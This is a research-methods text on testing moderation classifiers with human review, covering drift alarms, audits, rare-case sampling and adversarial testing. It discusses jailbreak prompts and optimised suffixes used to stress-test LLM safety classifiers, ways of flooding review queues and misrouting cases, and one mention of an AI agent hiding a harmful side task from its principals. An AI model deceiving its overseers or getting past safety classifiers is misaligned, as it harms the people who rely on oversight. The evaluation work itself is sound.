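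Each system should also run on a paired stream that is identical for the first four weeks and then continues with ordinary messages. Without it, an experimenter might attribute a change in week five to the slang when it was really caused by a busy season or a model that drifts as it retrains. The paired stream also lets the experimenter measure how much adapting worsens performance when the messages haven't changed. In the grid of twelve cells, the adaptive system was a point worse than the fixed-threshold system on clean data, which could happen if it kept moving its cut-off in response to noise.

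The results should include accuracy over time as well as an average. Suppose one system catches 84% of harmful messages for the first ten days after a shift and 92% for the next thirty, while another catches 90% throughout. Both average 90%, but the second is clearly better if most of the damage from a new scam happens in its first week.

### Giving the other systems the same labels

An adaptive system's lead may come only from its newer labels. In the grid, the adaptive system caught 90% of harmful messages on shifted data and the fixed-threshold system caught 84%. To find out how much of the 6-point difference comes from adapting, the experimenter can add a control that receives the same labels but resets its cut-off every Monday. This control is also adaptive by the definitions used here, but it follows the calendar instead of reacting to an alarm or the workload. If it catches 88%, newer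 labels and routine retuning account for 4 of the 6 points, and the more elaborate system adds only 2. The fully automated system should get the labels on the same schedule.

Unequal information can even reverse a result, as it did in Leong's (2026) preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, which compares alarms that monitor a stream of classifier scores for changes. In one test, the shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. An alarm based on a betting rule, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected the change in all ten streams, and a simpler alarm detected it in four. But the betting rule had learned what normal traffic looked like from 500 scores, and the simpler alarm from 100. Given the same 500 scores, the simpler alarm also detected all ten changes, and it took about 72 prompts on average, compared with 123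 for the betting rule. Leong withdrew the claim that the betting rule was better at detecting weak changes.

### Why every system needs a random audit

Most labels come from the review queue, so they aren't representative even when every system gets the same ones. In the running example, the classifier is wrong on 40% of the messages staff review and on about 1% of the rest. An error rate measured in the queue is therefore a poor estimate of the rate across the whole service, and a model retrained only on the queue learns mostly from borderline cases.

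After the rule change, for example, the queue would contain only 10 of each day's 200 newly banned messages, and the system's records would not identify the other 190 as errors.

The solution is to draw an audit sample at random from the whole stream of messages, whatever their scores, and have a separate panel label it. At 50 messages a day, a ten-day sample would include about 475 that the classifier had decided alone. The panel would find about 5 errors among them if nothing had changed, and 14 or 15 after the change of rules. The audit can reveal the problem without anyone guessing what kind of shift to look for.

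If every system processes the same stream, one audit sample can score them all. When the experiment sends different messages to different systems, each system needs its own sample, drawn at the same rate. Auditing only the adaptive system would give it unbiased labels that the other systems lacked. If the systems may learn from the audit, the experimenter has to score them on each audited message before releasing its label.

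An audit also uses up reviews. Staff raise accuracy by 20 percentage points on the messages in the queue, so if the audit took 50 of the 500 daily reviews, the service would lose up to about 10 of the 100 extra correct decisions that review provides. The true loss is probably smaller, because the service would drop the queued messages it was most sure about.

### An alarm tested on 800 streams

Many adaptive systems change only after an alarm, so the experimenter needs to know how often the alarm works, how long it takes and how often it goes off falsely. The main experiment in Leong's preprint measures all three for four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are much larger.

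Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets. Each set held a different kind of prompt: harmful prompts that a language model had reworded, prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless text, publicly known attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and prompts with suffixes that software had optimised to fool a classifier. The experiment had 800 runs in total, using 20 random seeds and two settings for the alarm. Each run also had a paired stream of 500 harmless prompts with no shift.

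The alarm compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 90% of the early scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at that point is 0.30. Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

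All 800 shifted streams eventually set off the alarm, but 68 did so before the shift began. In 45 runs, including 7 of those 68, the paired stream also set it off. Leong counted the remaining 694 runs, or 86.8%, as valid detections. Without the paired streams, the figure would have been 91.5%.

With the 100-score setting, a valid alarm took 39.7 prompts on average. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift, so a service can't rely on a delay measured on another classifier. Detecting reworded prompts took 28 prompts with DeBERTa, 70 with Llama Guard and 86 with ShieldGemma, but DeBERTa was the slowest of the four with the optimised suffixes.

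False alarms occurred in 2.0% of the unshifted streams for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa. The 9.5% rate is high for the message service, which handles 10,000 messages a day, or twenty stretches of 500, and so would get about two false alarms a day. These rates aren't fully independent estimates, because one of the streams used to set the threshold contained the same 500 prompts as the paired streams.

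Ordinary traffic is also more varied than the harmless prompts in the main experiment. When Leong mixed in sources such as coding requests, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### A recalibration that failed silently

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a possible response to the alarm. This method replaces a single answer with a set of possible labels. The sets are sized so that coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the right label, is about 90% on familiar data. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains, and a service could send that case to a person.

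After a shift, the method gives more weight to old calibration cases that resemble the new data. It finds them by training a small model to tell old cases from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old from new perfectly. Because no old case resembled the new data, every old case received the same minimum weight. The weighting therefore had almost no effect, and the system gave no error message.

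On reworded prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the recalibration raised it only to 19%. DeBERTa was the exception, as its coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% but recovered to 78.5%. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers before comparing old and new cases helped the two large classifiers on the publicly known attacks. Llama Guard's coverage on those attacks rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

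But Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, so the system may have recovered coverage by abstaining often. A system that puts both labels in every set has 100% coverage and sends every case to staff. In a comparison that involves human review, coverage is therefore of little use without the review rate.

### Separating new wording from a new share of harmful prompts

Leong's streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the alarm could have reacted to the new wording, the rise in harmful prompts, or both. Leong acknowledges this and describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, which is different from detecting a loss of accuracy. The recalibration has the same problem. The method assumes that only the inputs change, but all its old cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

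Two more kinds of stream would separate the explanations:

| Share of harmful prompts | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Leong's paired stream | Missing: effect of wording alone |
| Rises | Missing: effect of the share alone | Leong's shifted stream |

The first missing stream keeps the harmful share at, say, 10% throughout and switches at prompt 500 to reworded versions of both harmless and harmful prompts. Both kinds need rewording because slang and translation affect harmless messages too. The second stream switches at prompt 500 to harmful prompts in their original wording. If the alarm goes off as quickly in that stream as in Leong's, the new wording contributed little to the detection.

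One of the five shifts already seems to offer a partial answer. In that shift, the software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long prompts the classifier received only the harmless surrounding text, and the alarm still went off. But most of the other 100 still included their harmful passage, and those passages alone might have triggered the alarm.

A change in wording alone could be much harder to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the alarm detected 80% of the changes only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. Only 10% of messages at the message service are harmful, so the alarm might not go off even if senders reworded every harmful message. An alternative, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% change in the same simulation but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is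 unknown, because one run gave nearly 100% and another 6.6%.

### When the reviewers change

Reviewers can get tired, bored or more skilled even when the classifier's data stays the same. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 photographs, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. Half of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Large declines were rare on this easy task, but they may be more common in harder work. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

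Mou and colleagues trained three versions of a system that can hand photographs to a person. The first ignored time. The second used a separate deferral rule, fixed in advance, for each of 50 positions in the session. The third also learned the usual pattern, but received feedback during the session on whether the person was right about the last photograph it handed over. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three of the 18 real annotators.

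| Annotator's pattern | Ignores time (%) | Timetable (%) | Timetable and feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Mild decline in the second half | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |

Accounting for time helped in every case, but the timetable did as well as the system with feedback. When the researchers withheld feedback from the third version, it lost at most 0.36 points. If they had compared it only with the version that ignores time, they might have credited the whole gain to feedback, when most of it came from knowing how the person usually performs at each point in the session.

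The simulated experts were equally likely to be right on easy and hard photographs, but the version with feedback still gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points when the researchers replayed the three annotators' actual answers. With only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could be chance. The paper also reports gains on chest X-rays and hateful tweets, but the researchers exaggerated or invented the drift in those tests, so they show whether the method can follow a changing expert, not how much a hospital or platform would gain.

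Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points for five steps, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points, but the system's lead over the version that ignores time still shrank, in one case from 2.15 points to 0.74. In another test, the session ran ten steps longer than in training, and the third annotator's accuracy was 10 points lower than at the end of the usual session. The system with feedback did 1.6 points worse than the version that ignores time, and the timetable stayed slightly ahead. A test of an adaptive system should therefore include changes that were not in its training.

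An experimenter also has to separate reviewer drift from data drift. If the new slang arrives mostly in the evening, when reviewers are tired, either the slang or the fatigue could explain a drop in their accuracy. The experimenter can separate the two by spreading each kind of message evenly over the working day, and can measure how accuracy changes with hours worked by recording the time of every decision.

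The labels are also incomplete here, because the system gets feedback on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it sends to that reviewer. Mou and colleagues point out that a system can't detect a reviewer's recovery if it has almost stopped deferring to them. They suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. The random audit can provide this feedback if the ordinary staff also answer the audited messages, without seeing the panel's labels.

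## Testing on rare cases

An ordinary test set holds too few rare cases to show how well a system handles them. At the invented message service, 1 in 1,000 messages is an attempt to recruit someone to move stolen money, so a random sample of 3,000 would hold about three. A classifier that catches only 40% of these recruitment messages would catch all three about one time in sixteen. With 300 recruitment messages, the 95% interval would be about 5.5 points either side of 40%, but the service would have to label about 300,000 messages to find that many. That is a month of traffic, and labeling it at 25 messages an hour would take 12,000 hours.

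### Looking where rare cases are likely to be

The service can avoid most of that work by labelling more of the messages that are likely to be of the rare kind, then correcting for this afterwards. If it knows what the rare kind looks like, it can label a larger share of messages with those features, such as a mention of bank accounts. Otherwise it can set each message's chance of selection using a classifier's score. Either way, the service has to select messages for the panel at random, give every message some chance of selection, and record that chance.

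A message's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so a message with a 1-in-100 chance stands for 100 messages.

**Estimated catch rate = total weight of the rare cases the system caught ÷ total weight of all the rare cases in the sample**

Suppose a separate model, built to spot recruitment messages, gives a high score to 6,000 of the month's 300,000 messages.

| Score | Messages | Share labelled | Weight | Recruitment messages found | Of those, caught by the system |
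|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 50 | 28 |
| Low | 294,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is (28 × 4 + 0 × 100) ÷ (50 × 4 + 1 × 100), or 37%. Without weights, it would be 28 out of 51, or 55%, because the sample has too many messages that are easy to recognise. Suppose the true figure is 40%, and 200 of the month's recruitment messages are in the high group and 100 are in the low group.

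The estimate depends heavily on the single message from the low group, which carries a third of the total weight. If the panel had found none there, the estimate would have been 56%. If it had found two that the system missed, the estimate would have been 28%. Neither result would be surprising, since the chance of finding none is 37% and the chance of finding two is 18%. The standard error is about 14 points, compared with 7 if all 51 messages had equal weights, so an experimenter who ignored the weights would report an interval half as wide as it should be. The method is still more precise than a plain random sample of the same size, 4,440 messages, which would hold four or five recruitment messages and have a standard error of about 23 points.

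A better score for choosing messages, one that put only 10 of the 300 recruitment messages in the low group, would cut the standard error to about 7 points. The score should preferably come from a different model than the one under test. A classifier gives low scores to the messages it confidently misses, so sampling by its own score puts the heaviest weights on the errors that are most important to find. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) also updates the selection probabilities as labels come in, for tasks with as few as one rare case per million. In experiments with a fixed number of labels, the method had a lower average squared error than existing methods.

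### Cases from old files and cases written by hand

Old case files are a convenient source of rare cases, but they contain only the ones that were caught. If the current classifier caught most of them, a test on those files will overstate its performance. Reweighting the cases can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely each case was to get into the files.

Handwritten cases have no weights either, so a system that catches 80% of them doesn't necessarily catch 80% of real cases. Handwritten cases are useful for testing kinds of content that the service expects but hasn't yet seen, and for checking that a new version still catches what the old one did. If 300 messages are written from ten templates, they are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. The writers shouldn't see the classifier's answers while they work, or they will start writing whatever gets past it, which makes the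 cases adversarial data.

### Benchmarks made by thinning out classes

Researchers often make a long-tail benchmark from a balanced collection of photographs by deleting most of the images in some classes. A class of trucks might keep 50 training images while a class of cats keeps 5,000. This tests whether a classifier can learn from few examples, but the trucks themselves are no harder to recognise than before and their labels are no less reliable.

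Real rare classes vary much more. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used 630,544 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck made up over 60% of the animal images, while pangolins appeared in only 22 images. A conventionally trained classifier had 46 training images of crested guineafowl and 41 of servals, a kind of wild cat. It recognised 95% of the guineafowl test images but only 45% of the serval images. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test images of each, but the scarcity of training images can't explain a gap that large.

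Thinned benchmarks, which make some classes rare by removing training examples, are even less suitable for testing human review. People already know what a truck looks like, so they will do well on the classes where the classifier does badly. Moderators don't have this advantage with a kind of fraud they have never seen. The test set also usually stays balanced, so reviewers would see the "rare" classes as often as the common ones.

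In *AdAUC*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) prefer AUROC, the ranking measure that Xu and colleagues used for confidence, because common classes dominate accuracy. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the paper's illustration, an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUROC from 0.714 to 0.762. But AUROC measures only the order of a classifier's scores, so evaluating a system in which people make some of the decisions still requires catch and false-alarm rates for each class.

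### Sending unfamiliar animals to people

Miao and colleagues used the Gorongosa photographs to build an early system that sends images of unfamiliar species to people. The usual confidence score compares the known classes with one another, so it can be high even for an image that resembles none of them. Their system instead uses an energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes and tends to indicate low confidence when none of those outputs is strong.

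The researchers trained the classifier on 26 categories and tested it with images from 14 others. With either the usual score or the energy score, the classifier decided about 80% of ordinary images without human review. The usual score flagged 59.3% of the images from the 14 other categories, and the energy score flagged 90.1%. That comparison favours the energy score, because the researchers had tuned it on different images from the same 14 categories. The next batch included 15 categories absent from the training and tuning data, and the energy score flagged 75.7% of the images from those categories.

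People labelled the flagged images, which made up 21.3% of the batch, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those labels and its own confident answers. The retrained classifier's accuracy, averaged over categories, was 77.2%, compared with 75.8% for conventional training with human labels on every image.

The researchers then ran the system on 623,333 new photographs. Two species had arrived in the park since training, and the system flagged 20 of 24 images of African wild dogs and 4 of 5 of leopards. With only five leopard images, the 95% interval for the share flagged runs from 28% to 99%, and the images weren't independent because the cameras took photographs in pairs. Nobody had labelled the whole set, so the counts may also have left out other images. Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen confident answers and found 88.6% of them right, but a check of that size had only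 about a 1% chance of including any of the five missed images. *Temporal Flow Mask Attention for Open-Set Long-Tailed Recognition of Wild Animals* (2022) also studied the combination of unfamiliar and scarce species.

The system flagged about 133,000 photographs, and 24 of them showed a newly arrived species, so a reviewer would see one about every 5,500 images. Miao and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and didn't test whether reviewers spot an animal that rare.

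### Reviewers miss more when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

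A test set with many rare cases gives a narrow confidence interval, but reviewers will probably catch more of those cases in the test than they would on the job. A classifier with fixed settings gives the same answer to a message however common that kind of message is, so this test set overstates the performance of only the systems with human review.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14) and had no clear effect on sensitivity. People therefore miss more targets when targets are rare but tend to raise fewer false alarms, so a test enriched with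 extra targets is likely to misestimate both rates. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found smaller effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

How often reviewers find a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players screened luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the message service, a fifth of the review queue is harmful, so reviewers see plenty of targets, but they could still miss most of the recruitment messages.

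### Do professionals do better?

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal queue of a working breast-screening clinic, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. One of the clinic's 14 radiologists read each scan. Later, six of them read all 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

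The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but the standard model predicts about 10% in the clinic if only the radiologists' criterion changed and their sensitivity stayed the same. With only 50 healthy scans, the difference from the prediction could be chance, but something about the clinic, such as interruptions, may also have made the task harder.

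Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that trained screeners also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that rarity didn't increase misses, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to show an effect. Feedback seems to matter more than expertise. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on spotting cancerous blood cells in which rarity changed the criterion of both experts and novices when they got feedback, but had no significant effect on either group without it. Moderators seldom learn right away whether their decisions were correct, so the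 effect at the message service might be smaller than in the laboratory, and an experiment shouldn't give reviewers feedback they wouldn't get on the job.

It is unclear how much AI assistance changes this. The scans in Evans and colleagues' study carried marks from computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that points out suspicious areas, and the clinic still missed 30%, but the study had no comparison without the marks. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the influences on the effect but didn't estimate how much they matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude from a study of 60 people that inattention causes many of the misses. If so, a cue on the right message might help. But a reviewer who waits for cues might also look less carefully at messages without one, so a realistic share of the rare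 cases in a comparison of assisted systems should have no cue.

### Planting known cases in the queue

Evans and colleagues' method lets an experimenter test reviewers on known cases at close to the normal rate. They gave each planted scan a fictitious name and record and kept it out of the official results. No radiologist reported noticing one. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners the weapon was fake as soon as they detect it.

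Planting known cases can change the behaviour an experiment is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When 50 displays with a known target and feedback were added to a block of 250, the students found a larger share of the ordinary targets. When there were two possible targets and the planted displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking version, participants looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted target. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and didn't depend on feedback alone. An experimenter who only wants to measure performance should therefore plant few cases and withhold feedback until the end.

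The service can keep the number of planted messages low by testing the classifier first. Suppose it has collected 300 recruitment messages and runs the classifier on all of them at once. The classifier catches 120, or 40%. The routing rule would send 60 of the 300 to staff, including 24 that the classifier caught, so the service needs to plant only those 60. About two real recruitment messages reach the 500-message queue each day. Planting two more a day raises recruitment messages from 0.4% to 0.8% of the queue, and the test takes 30 days.

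If staff catch 30 of the 60, the whole system catches 96 + 30 = 126 of the 300 recruitment messages, or 42%, and review adds 2 points. If the service instead gives staff all 60 in a single afternoon, and they catch 42 because they have started to expect them, the system appears to catch 46%, and the apparent benefit of review triples to 6 points. In the slower test, the staff's catch rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points, but this adds only 1.3 points of uncertainty to the whole system's catch rate because staff see only a fifth of the recruitment messages.

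The service should include harmless messages among those it plants, to measure false alarms, and should plant messages at the same rate in every system with reviewers. If the routing rules differ, each system needs its own set of planted messages, because one rule may send reviewers twice as many recruitment messages as another, making them less rare in that queue. An adaptive system must not learn from the planted messages, because the test would then supply examples that ordinary traffic lacks.

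## Testing against an adversary

An adversary keeps changing a message until it gets through, whereas a rare message stays the same whichever system screens it. The result of a test on adversarial data therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system. In the grid of twelve cells, the fixed-threshold system caught 64% of the disguised messages. That figure means little unless the experimenter also reports what the senders knew, how hard they worked and how many tries they had.

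### Knowledge, effort and number of tries

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that uses signals from inside an image classifier to flag pictures that someone may have altered. They counted an attack as a failure if the classifier still named the picture correctly or the detector flagged it. With the detector set to flag 5% of unaltered pictures, the system withstood 99.3% of attacks by software that targeted only the classifier. When the software also tried to avoid the detector, the system withstood 21% to 23%. Both tests used the same system and the same limit on how much the software could alter each picture.

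*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) points out that many defences work only while attackers don't know about them. Its own defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. The invented message service should therefore assume that attackers know its cut-offs, which kinds of message go to staff and when staff work, because a former employee could reveal these details and a patient sender could work them out. The service may also want to test against less informed attackers, who probably send most of its disguised messages, but it should report those results separately.

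Which system looks better can also depend on how much change an attacker is allowed to make, and an experiment that tests only one limit would miss this. Yun and colleagues compared their detector with an older one against attackers who knew about the detectors. When attackers could make only very small changes, the system with the older detector withstood 88% of attacks and the system with the new one withstood 75%. When the limit was about three times as large, the older one withstood 14% and the new one 34%.

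The 34% comes from a different attack method than the 21% to 23% above, although both methods used full knowledge of the system and the same limit. A system's score under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its robustness, because somebody may find a stronger attack. Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on their detector as future work.

Suppose each disguised message independently has a 2% chance of getting past the service. A sender with 50 tries then has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the service suspends an account after three removed messages, the chance falls to 6%. The test should include any such limit, and the report should plot the chance of success against the number of tries.

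Attackers also learn from what happens to each message. A fully automated system decides at once, while a message that goes to staff may wait for hours, which slows down an attacker who is experimenting. The test should reproduce this delay and let attackers see it, because instant answers from every system would remove an advantage of human review, and because attackers can infer from a wait that the classifier was unsure.

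### How long it takes to find a failure

An experiment can also score a classifier by how much effort people need to make it fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier on such passages in three rounds, then measured how long people took to find a new failure.

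| Contractors' method | Original classifier (minutes per failure) | Retrained classifier (minutes per failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 20 | 44 |
| Writing with a software tool | 13 | 26 |

An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. On 100,033 fresh passages, the original and retrained classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Both were so accurate on ordinary data that the difference between them appeared only when people looked for failures.

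In the experiment with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day, so that all the classifiers faced about the same number of hours of attack, and didn't tell contractors which one they had. They calculated the average time per success by dividing the total time, including time that produced no successes, by the number of successes. They equalised hours instead of successes because contractors differed in skill, and a classifier that faced the more skilled ones would have looked weaker. Two other contractors checked each successful passage to confirm that it contained an injury, and a third settled disagreements.

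Minutes per failure doesn't measure how serious the failures are. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and found those that beat the retrained one somewhat less serious. The doubling in time may therefore understate the improvement. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. The contractors' results were therefore too favourable to the classifier.

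The times are now out of date because they describe a small model from 2022 and attackers who worked by hand. An earlier attempt to train a language model to do the attacking had failed. The measure is still useful for comparing systems, as long as the same attackers attack all of them in the same period.

### What there is to attack

Ziegler and colleagues tested a classifier with no reviewers behind it. A system with human review gives attackers more to aim at.

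| Part of the system | What a successful attack does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Gets a harmful message a confident "harmless" | Harmful messages passed without review |
| Routing rule | Sends a case to whoever is less likely to get it right | Accuracy on kept and routed cases, with and without the attack |
| Reviewer | Gets a person to approve a harmful message | Misses among reviewed messages |
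| Queue | Uses up the reviews | Extra reviews, waiting times and harmful messages missed as a result |

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the routing rule alone. In their main experiment, a system divided photographs in 100 classes between a classifier and three simulated experts. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right on the classes assigned to it. The third was weak, with only a few classes, and the attacker knew this. One attack tried to send each photograph to anyone except the best choice. The others steered photographs to a particular expert, as someone might do in league with a specialist who gets paid per case. These are the accuracies of an existing method and of a version that the researchers trained to resist such attacks:

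| Attack | Existing method (%) | Defended version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Away from the best choice | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4 | 64.8 |

The experiment assumed that altering a photograph didn't change the classifier's answer or any expert's, so the whole drop from 72.8% to 17.2% came from giving photographs to the wrong party. Two other experiments, with trained models as the experts, had similar results. When the task was finding objects in pictures, the same kind of attack cut the existing method's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and the defended version's from 43.9 to 39.0. When the task was predicting house prices, steering cases to the weakest expert raised the existing method's typical error from 0.17 to 0.41, while the defended version's error stayed close to 0.18.

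The experts were simulated, so these figures don't predict what would happen to a team of human moderators. A moderator who receives a message in a language they can't read can pass it to a colleague, but the simulated experts couldn't. A real attack could also be worse, because a disguise that misleads the routing rule may mislead the classifier too.

The defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks. If attackers steer photographs away from the best choice, the defended version has the higher overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 15% of cases. For attacks that steer towards the weak expert, the break-even share is about 10%. At the message service, only 3% of harmful messages are disguised, so a defence with the same loss would lower its average accuracy. But that share could rise quickly if senders learned that disguises work.

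An attack on the review queue can do harm even if none of the attacker's messages gets through. On an ordinary day, the service's 500 reviewed messages include 100 harmful ones, of which staff catch 90 and the classifier alone would have caught 50. Suppose someone sends 1,000 harmless but odd messages that the classifier is unsure about. The queue grows to 1,500, staff read a random third of it, and the classifier decides the rest. Staff see about 33 of the harmful messages and catch 30, and the classifier catches about 33 of the other 67. Together they catch about 63, which is only 13 more than the classifier would have caught alone, down from 40 more on an ordinary day. A test that counted only the attacker's harmful messages would miss this loss, because the attacker sent none.

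Ordinary changes in the data can also cause a flood of flags. When Yun and colleagues gave their detector harmless pixelated pictures without changing its cut-off, it flagged 79% of them. An experimenter measuring the extra load from an attack should therefore compare the load with and without the attack on the same days' data.

### Assuming that reviewers never make mistakes

Song and colleagues designed their defence for systems such as driver assistance, where someone might put stickers on a road sign to fool the car. The car trains several new versions of its image classifier, and the attacker doesn't have these versions. If they disagree about an image, the system can ask a person. The researchers assumed that this person always answers correctly, because attackers try to keep their changes too small for people to notice. They said the analysis could be extended to include human errors.

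The assumption that the operator is always right affects much of the result. In preliminary measurements with 20 new versions, at least one disagreed with the others on 51% of the altered pictures. If any disagreement sent a picture to the operator, about half of the altered pictures would count as correct for that reason alone. Song and colleagues note that under this assumption a system could reach perfect accuracy by sending everything to the operator, so they also report how often the system sends unaltered pictures to the operator.

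Later evidence contradicts the assumption, at least for small pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained an image classifier to resist alterations, then collected the 2,629 altered test images that still fooled it. Three members of the research team classified these images with an average accuracy of about 64%, calculated from their reported scores. They did about 25% worse than on the unaltered versions, even though nobody had designed the alterations to fool people. The paper also cites earlier work in which images altered to fool a classifier trained to resist such attacks fooled people more easily than other altered images did. The assumption may therefore become less safe as classifiers improve.

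Reviewers do even worse on some deliberately deceptive material, such as the transcripts in Xu and colleagues' replay in which an AI agent might have been hiding a harmful side task from the people it worked for. An attacker who knew what moderators look for might be harder to catch than those agents.

At the message service, assuming perfect reviewers would more than double the apparent benefit of review under attack. Suppose that, of every 100 disguised harmful messages, the classifier removes 50 and passes 30 with high confidence, and sends the other 20 to staff. Without review, the classifier would catch 10 of those 20, so the fully automated system catches 60 in total. Staff catch 14 of the 20, so the fixed-threshold system catches 64. With perfect reviewers it would catch 70, and review would seem to add 10 percentage points instead of 4.

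### Multiplying the parts' success rates

Calculating a system's robustness from separate tests of its parts can overestimate it. In one of Yun and colleagues' tests, a classifier alone withstood 55.9% of attacks, and the detector flagged 73.0% of all the altered pictures. If the two failed independently, an attack would get past both 44.1% × 27.0% = 11.9% of the time, and the whole system would withstand 88.1% of attacks. When measured, the whole system withstood 83.1%.

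The estimate should not have used the detector's overall rate, because a flag only helps when the classifier is wrong. The measured result implies that the detector flagged about 62% of the pictures the classifier got wrong and 82% of those it got right. For two other classifiers, the estimates of 74.0% and 68.3% were too low, as the measured figures were 77.4% and 74.6%. Because the error can go in either direction, no standard correction would fix it.

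Changing one part of a system can also change the rates a great deal. The detector's system withstood 21% to 23% of attacks with an ordinary classifier, but over 93% with one trained to resist alterations.

A moderator's miss rate on ordinary messages is also a poor guide to their miss rate on the disguised messages that reach the queue, since a disguise that makes the classifier unsure may also fool the moderator. The experimenter therefore has to send the attackers' messages through the whole system and record what comes out.

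### Reusing examples collected against one system

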